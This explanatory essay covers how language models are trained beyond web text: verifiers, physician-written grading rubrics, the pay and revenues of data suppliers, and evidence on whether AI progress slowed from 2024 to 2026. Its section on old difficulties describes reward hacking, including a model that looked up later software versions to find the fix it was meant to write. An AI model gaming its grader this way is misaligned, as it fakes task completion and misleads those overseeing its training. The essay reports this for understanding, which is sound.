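DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it had no dependable way to mark them, and it says reliable rewards for writing are difficult to construct. To mark answers to general requests, it trained another model to predict which of two answers is better, and used those predictions in only the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. If a verifier has flaws, a model can learn to exploit them instead of doing the task.

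Software can check a growing range of tasks. Proof checkers can verify proofs written in a formal language, as AlphaProof showed, and developers now have models grade open-ended answers against written lists of criteria, called rubrics. Physical experiments could in principle settle questions that no document answers. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests letting models use chemical or biological reagents to test their conclusions.

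Experiments are difficult to use this way because they are slow. A hospital laboratory could check a model's predictions about which drugs a strain of *Bacteroides* resists, supplying facts that nobody has published. But if each test took a day and the laboratory could run 1,000 at once, 5.3 million attempts would take more than 14 years. Trial and error on R1-Zero's scale is practical only when checking an attempt is fast and cheap, which is why most of the progress has been in mathematics and programming.

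### What the method still takes from human writing

DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and electronic books, including much mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this material with enabling the model to produce plausible attempts. Training could hardly have begun without it, because a model that solves only one problem in a thousand gets no useful signal from 98 per cent of its groups of attempts. R1-Zero solved about one AIME problem in six at the start of training.

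The problems also came from people, though they amount to very little text. DeepSeek used about 80,000 reasoning questions, including 26,000 from mathematics exams and competitions. The mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens each, or 3.2 million in total, about as much text as 23 books. Reinforcement learning therefore needs far less human text, but that text is unusual because each question must be hard, unambiguous and easy to mark.

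People also supply the standard of correctness. Mathematics questions come with answer keys. DeepSeek had no access to the official tests for 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites, so one of its older models wrote candidate tests. The researchers checked these against existing submissions. They discarded tests that contradicted submissions known to be correct, then chose those that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

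A model also learns little from problems it almost always solves. Once it solves a question 99 per cent of the time, another attempt yields only 0.08 bits of information, the same as when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so a stronger model needs harder questions. *Absolute Zero* shows that a model can write harder programming puzzles for itself and use Python to get the answers. In medicine or law, running code can't supply the answer, so developers have to find a specialist who knows it.

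## Paying experts for tasks and grading rules, 2022 to 2026

Developers often find specialists through suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists as contractors and sell their work. In 2024 DT Next described the two main kinds of work as writing answers for a model to imitate and rating a model's answers.

A physician rating answers might read two replies to a patient's question and pick the better one. Developers use such comparisons to train a second model, like the one DeepSeek used to score answers to general requests. Choosing between answers is quicker than writing one, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second model needs a large number of comparisons and tends to learn superficial preferences, such as favoring longer answers.

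Developers now also buy rubrics for grading open-ended answers and training environments, which are simulated workplaces, programs or games with tasks and a way of scoring them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a copy of Excel in which a model has to build a table of revenue by region. Software then compares the table with a correct one. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

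### One rubric, from draft to reward

Suppose a supplier asks a physician for a hard question about infections. She describes a patient with an abdominal abscess after a burst appendix. The laboratory has grown a gram-negative, rod-shaped bacterium that cannot survive in oxygen, and the model has to advise on treatment.

The physician's first draft of the rubric is a single line requiring the answer to identify the organism and treat it properly. A grader with no medical training can't judge what counts as "properly", so an editor asks the physician what she would look for, and she splits the line into separate criteria. The editor then tries the rubric on answers from an existing model. One answer lists eight possible bacteria and six drugs, and scores well because the right ones are among them. The physician sees that this answer is useless and rewrites the criteria so that an answer can't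 score well by listing many possibilities.

The table shows the revised rubric applied to two answers. The labels and weights come from Gunjal and colleagues, whose rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names *Bacteroides* as the most likely genus | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends draining the abscess | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
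| Chooses a drug that works against *Bacteroides*, such as metronidazole | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that other bacteria are probably present and need treatment | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests checking local drug resistance | Optional | 0.3 | No | No |
| Avoids relying on gentamicin alone | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

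r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answer A earns 2.9/4.9, or 0.59, and answer B earns 4.6/4.9, or 0.94.

Training then works as it does with a verifier, except that another model checks each attempt against the rubric. If the physician had only marked answers as perfect or not, A and B would both have scored zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the difference between them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) likewise turns specialists' feedback into rubrics to get a more detailed reward.

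### Who has to write the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared several ways of using expert material to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading rubrics written by physicians, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 other conversations from it.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench (per cent) |
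|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rewards from a judge model's overall rating | 23.9 |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9 |

Models could therefore write grading rules about as well as physicians if they had a good answer to work from. Having that answer added 3.9 points. This model also learned far more from grading rules than from imitating expert answers.

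The test favoured rubrics because it also used them to grade answers. In the paper's main comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a mark out of ten, instead of adding up fixed weights.

### What experts, tasks and environments cost

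Pay varies widely. AFP interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 US cents per task on data-labelling platforms. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, paid less than the minimum wage in several countries, including $7 an hour to a worker in Germany. A trainer writing in The Spinoff describes her pay falling in steps to $25 an hour, and then to about $14 once she exceeded the time allowed. At the higher end, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reports of more than $50 an hour on some OpenAI assignments.

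Developers pay far more for a finished task, whose price covers the expert's time, checking and the supplier's margin. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and says that OpenAI has bought hundreds. It also counts more than 35 companies selling environments. The prices below come from its report and from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Purchase | Usual price | Source |
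|---|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |

A developer who wants exclusive use pays roughly four to five times as much, so sharing saves a lot of money. Digital never had that saving with XCON, because nobody else needed rules for configuring its computers.

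Suppliers' revenues have grown quickly. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in mid-2026 that the company had reached annualized revenue of $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier. That figure projects a recent month over a whole year and includes the money passed on to contractors. According to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what customers pay. Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 91 per cent of it from developers of general-purpose models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarized by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

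Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Scale AI was worth more than $29 billion after Meta invested in it in 2025. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that two of Mercor's rivals also have large annualized revenues: over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1.

These sums are large for a young industry but small for AI developers. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 spending. The annualized revenues of Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 add up to $3.5 billion, less than a fifth of OpenAI's projected spending.

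Mechanize, which sells training tasks, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay more for each one. It assumes that an attempt at a hard task takes about 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50 at the price of a leading 2025 model, and that attempts will become about five times longer within a year. At $7.50 each, 320 attempts cost $2,400, the figure Barber and Denain quote from Mechanize for the compute used on one task. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if a fault in it wastes $2,400 of compute. The reasoning is sound if higher prices buy better tasks, but Mechanize has a financial interest in the conclusion.

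### Why hiring cannot replace the web

These budgets are far from enough to replace ordinary text. Villalobos and colleagues imagine ten million people writing 70 trillion words a year, or 88 trillion tokens, which would require everyone to work all 365 days. With 250 working days, the total drops to 48 trillion words. Both figures assume that people type without stopping to think.

The full year comes to 29 billion hours of work. At $10 an hour the wages would be $292 billion, and at $50 an hour almost $1.5 trillion. Even if all the text were usable and repetition tripled its value, it would delay the shortage, which is forecast for 2028, by only about seven months.

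Mercor's payments are on a different scale. At an average of $50 an hour, two thirds of its revenue for the first half of 2026, about $410 million, would have paid contractors for 8.2 million hours, or about 8,000 people working full time over those six months. If they had all typed without pause, they would have produced about 25 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of Llama 3's training text. Developers buy expert work for what a model can learn from each task, and could not afford to buy training text in bulk this way.

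### Where the old difficulties return

Rubrics bring back the kind of justification that Tom Gruber's program prompted a surgeon to give. They also bring back the problem Nicholson described, that experts may not be able to state what they rely on. Programmers, for example, can write tests that a correct program has to pass. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that only some of the many programs that pass are well designed, and good design is much harder to test for.

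A model in training can find gaps in an expert's task or grading rules by itself and learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. In an expert system, by contrast, a missing condition caused an error in the cases where it mattered. One interviewee described a model that looked up later versions of the software it was supposed to repair and found the solution there. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to achieve.

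Tasks also go out of date as models improve. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2 to 3 per cent of attempts at the start, so that it has some successes to learn from. At 2 per cent, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73 per cent chance of including a success. Once the rate reaches about 70 per cent, a developer may discard the task and buy a harder one. The contractors interviewed by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, all reported getting less work as models improved, and the remaining work was harder and took longer. Foody (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. His company sells that knowledge, but his claim is compatible with the contractors' experience if each remaining task needs a more specialized person.

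Experts do not seem to be the scarcest resource. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding them "isn't that hard" compared with managing them and checking their work. The ADM+S Centre found that an insecure job market was pushing more professionals into data labelling. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalism graduate who could not get a staff reporting job and went to work labelling data for Meta. Experts may still be the scarcest resource in very narrow specialities, where only a few people in the world could write a question that the best models fail.

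### Contractors who submit machine-written work

Companies that pay experts for tasks and grading rules cannot always be sure that the work came from the expert, as a knowledge engineer in 1980 could. Several contractors have told New Scientist that they use chatbots for work they are supposed to do themselves, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. One, called Alice in the report, said the practice was widespread and only careless people got caught. Another, Bob, had used AI himself before his employer promoted him to a job that included catching others. A third, Carol, used one model to invent a scenario and a second to produce the accompanying files.

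In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports similar accounts from contractors working on OpenAI's models. One said that employers had caught "tons" of people using AI in a group of thousands. Internal instructions told reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it was unreliable, and to look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it finds doing so. Another contractor admitted choosing the worst answers on purpose. All these accounts come from a few anonymous workers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

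Mark Lee, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, told New Scientist that this was unlikely to cause model collapse, because even 10 per cent human data would prevent it. That agrees with the Wikipedia experiment, in which keeping a tenth of the real data almost stopped the decline. But if a developer pays an expert's rate for a physician's judgement and the physician submits a chatbot's answer unchanged, the developer gets no more of the physician's unwritten knowledge than the chatbot already had.

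### What no longer has to be done by hand

A rubric applies only to its own question, whereas a rule in XCON could interact with thousands of others. A rubric with 20 criteria has 190 pairs of criteria to check, and adding ten thousand more rubrics doesn't change that number. Two physicians may still give contradictory advice in different rubrics, and training will then push the model toward both. That can make the model worse, but the rest of the material can be used even if nobody finds the contradiction.

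XCON's engineers replaced rules that had become wrong, whereas developers replace tasks because the model has mastered them. Most of what the model learned from those tasks should remain in its parameters. Some rubrics do need updating as XCON's rules did, though. If *Bacteroides* became widely resistant to metronidazole, the physician's third criterion would reward bad advice until someone changed it.

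Models have also taken over much of the routine work. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 questions in their medical training set. Paying experts even $200 per rubric would have cost about $4 million. Rubrics also make grading cheaper, because they helped small judge models more than large ones. The test measured whether a judge preferred a practitioner-approved answer to an altered version. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 is moving towards automatically generated data, such as descriptions of videos, and earns gross margins of 80 to 90 per cent on ready-made datasets. According to PYMNTS, Mercor claims to spend three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, but that comparison seems to exclude payments to contractors, who receive most of its revenue.

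### Whether the training carries over to other fields

An expert system could apply only the rules it had been given, so its builders had to interview experts for each new subject. A model might generalize from the tasks a developer has paid for to fields where the developer has bought none. If so, the developer can hire experts in a sample of occupations instead of all of them.

Gunjal and colleagues found that training on one kind of question helped somewhat with another. They trained a model on science questions with rubrics and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It scored up to 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings. But they had chosen training questions that matched GPQA-Diamond's subjects, so only the format was new to the model.

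The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a broader result. Researchers used expert-written rubrics to train models to follow complex instructions, and the models also improved on tests of multi-step work that were not used in training. This held for models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Following instructions is more likely to carry over to other tasks than knowing which drug treats an abscess, because it is useful in almost any job.

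Other evidence suggests that transfer is limited. Gunjal and colleagues found that one general rubric, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what mattered in particular cases. One founder told Barber and Denain that skills from mathematics tasks do not transfer very well, although the model in *Absolute Zero* improved considerably at mathematics by practising only on code. A direct test would be to train one model on rubrics from, say, medicine and law and another on accounting rubrics, then compare how much each improved at accounting.

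Even if training on one occupation's tasks did not help a model with any other occupation, developers might be able to afford the tasks. At $1,000 a task, a developer could buy 1,000 tasks in each of 1,000 occupations for $1 billion, about what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. If each occupation needed 20,000 tasks, the number of questions in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set, the cost would be $20 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. Developers would also have to keep buying harder tasks as their models mastered the first ones.

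## Whether progress slowed as text grew scarce, 2024 to 2026

If good text had run short and nothing else had made up for it, language models should have started to improve more slowly. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would halt scaling. Others were more pessimistic by late 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines from that time claiming that "scaling was dead" because larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains.

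### Claims of "peak data"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." A slide called data the fossil fuel of AI (Low, 2024). According to McKay's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, he predicted that pretraining as developers knew it would end, and that systems able to reason and act more independently would follow. He thought existing data could still take AI further, so he did not predict an immediate stall.

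Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in January 2025 that developers had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" during 2024, TRT World reports. That is hard to reconcile with developers' disclosures. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the estimated effective stock of training text.

Researchers who studied the supply of text disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Shayne Longpre, who led the audit of websites that block crawlers, told Nature he strongly suspected the shortage was already having an effect. Pablo Villalobos, who led the study behind the 2028 forecast, said he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

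### Scores across many benchmarks

Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A combined index can track progress for longer than a single test, which stops being informative once models get nearly everything right.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how it built a similar index for mathematics. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

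P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Software finds the values that best fit all the results, so researchers can compare models that took different tests.

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It later fitted separate trend lines to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. Record scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The table compares some of the reasoning models with their trend line.

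| Model | Release | Score | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

Epoch AI fitted the line to these models, so a close match is unsurprising, but if progress had slowed, the later ones would have fallen below it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a better check because it came out in September 2026, after the last model used for the fit. Epoch AI gave it 167 points, and the line predicted 165.

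The size of the acceleration is uncertain. GPT-4's score of 126 has a 90 per cent confidence interval from 121 to 130, so the rate of improvement before 2024 is not known precisely. The post *General capability* also objects that the distance between points depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. This objection weakens the claim that progress sped up, but not the evidence against a stall, because if progress had stalled, scores would have stopped rising on any scale.

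### Why GPT-4.5 disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pretraining it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Many people took its lukewarm reception as confirmation that pretraining had stopped working.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tested this by using Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate predicted. It also scored 137.6 on the Capabilities Index, two points above the trend for models without reasoning. The larger run therefore seems to have produced about the improvement that OpenAI should have expected.

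Reasoning models offered more for less money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with rough costs of $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. With the newer methods, the same post-training budget could give equal performance after $20 million of pretraining. Epoch AI warns that this tenfold saving is approximate and varies between benchmarks.

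DeepSeek's models show the effect of later training more directly, because V3 and R1 share their pretraining. V3 scored 133.1 on the index, while R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. The difference of 6.6 points is about what models without reasoning gained in a year. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025, with and without reasoning, differed by 5.7 points. But an early reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about a point higher than the ordinary one.

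Limited computing capacity also gave OpenAI a reason not to pretrain a much larger model in 2025. Continuing the growth in training compute from earlier GPT models would have required 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this would take at least 200,000 graphics chips, and probably more, out of the roughly 500,000 that OpenAI had at the start of the year. The run would have occupied about half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and serving customers.

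A shortage of text probably would not have prevented such a run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the effective stock. Even with fivefold overtraining, at 100 tokens per parameter, it would need only about 130 trillion.

### OpenAI's pretraining error

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining error of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured the error as log-perplexity, the average penalty per token described earlier, on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training.

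In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, error falls as much in six months of the later period as in three and a half years of the earlier one.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still works. The figures also show why people had doubted it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 (December 2025) was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4 (March 2023). The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from post-training, and its pretraining only began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3.

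Part of the long plateau may come from how the error was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the software that splits text into tokens. If the newer software splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, the error per token rises by 11 per cent even if the model predicts the code equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would hide some of the progress made in 2023 and 2024. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

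The test also covers only code. Newer models may have trained on more code resembling OpenAI's, and if OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, later ones might predict it more easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure if regulators relied on it, because a very capable model can still predict some kinds of text badly.

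It is unclear whether larger training runs caused the improvement. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the error on general text by about 0.04. OpenAI's error on code has recently been falling by about four times that amount each year. This comparison is only suggestive because the formula has different constants for code. But better training data or methods probably also contributed, and OpenAI's graph cannot show how much.

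### Why outsiders cannot divide up the credit

To find out how much new text contributed to a model, a researcher would have to train it again without that text and keep everything else the same. Only the developer could do this for a leading model, because the companies that spend the most on compute keep their training data secret.

Estimates of training compute are of limited use here. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI, so a model can benefit from discoveries made with compute that isn't counted in its own training run. When a large model writes synthetic data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller model's training.

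Patel and Han (2026) ran the missing comparison on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public text collection and a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

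This fits the evidence that developers can get more out of text by choosing it carefully, but they still need new text. If developers scale model size and text together, using 12 times less compute means using about 3.5 times less text. Over six years, that is a 1.2-fold improvement a year, while demand for text has been growing 2.4-fold a year. GPT-4 also used millions of times as much compute as the largest of these experiments, and better data might matter more or less at that scale.

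In November 2026 METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, based partly on results from unreleased models. According to Globaia, METR itself said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

### Progress where answers are hard to check

The acceleration may be concentrated in tasks that a verifier can mark. In the study that described the mathematics index, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures:

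- the Capabilities Index;
- the mathematics index;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit for the other three was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. All three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where answers can be marked automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, and where developers have concentrated their efforts.

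Scores on WeirdML improved at a steady rate. WeirdML is a programming test with automatic marking, so this does not prove that progress depends on verifiers. It differs from other such tests in that a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

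In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, makes the stronger claim that models keep getting better at code and difficult mathematics while their prose and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He is about 40 per cent confident in this.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to build training datasets, thinks that most economically valuable skills barely appear in existing data. His example is complex bioinformatics analysis, where he says even OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30 per cent of the time, though one low score does not show whether models are improving. Ho expects developers to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data for specific skills, a prediction in which he has a commercial interest. That is nearly 30 times the combined annualized revenue of Mercor, Handshake and Micro1.

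Settling the question would require several years of consistently marked results from models on a test of, say, legal advice or essay writing. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of models, and it would like more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. The experiments with physicians' rubrics show that reinforcement learning can improve medical answers, but they compare training methods at a single point in time, so they cannot show a trend.

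### A slowdown that could still come

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. His point that reinforcement learning started from a low level also applies to post-training as a whole. If post-training began at a hundredth of the cost of pretraining and grew tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites, it would cost as much as pretraining after eight months.

Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at that rate for much more than a year. The limit is not yet visible in the Capabilities Index, where the best score rose by 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Developers may have found more efficient methods, or the improvement in pretraining may have come just as post-training became expensive.

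The lack of a slowdown by late 2026 is also weak evidence of what will happen when text runs out. The 2028 forecast assumed that developers would have reached 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. You did not expect even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. If compute grew fourfold a year from there, developers would reach the larger figure in about 2030, and only then would a single run need 400 trillion tokens, more than the estimated supply. With fivefold overtraining, demand would exceed supply about a year earlier.
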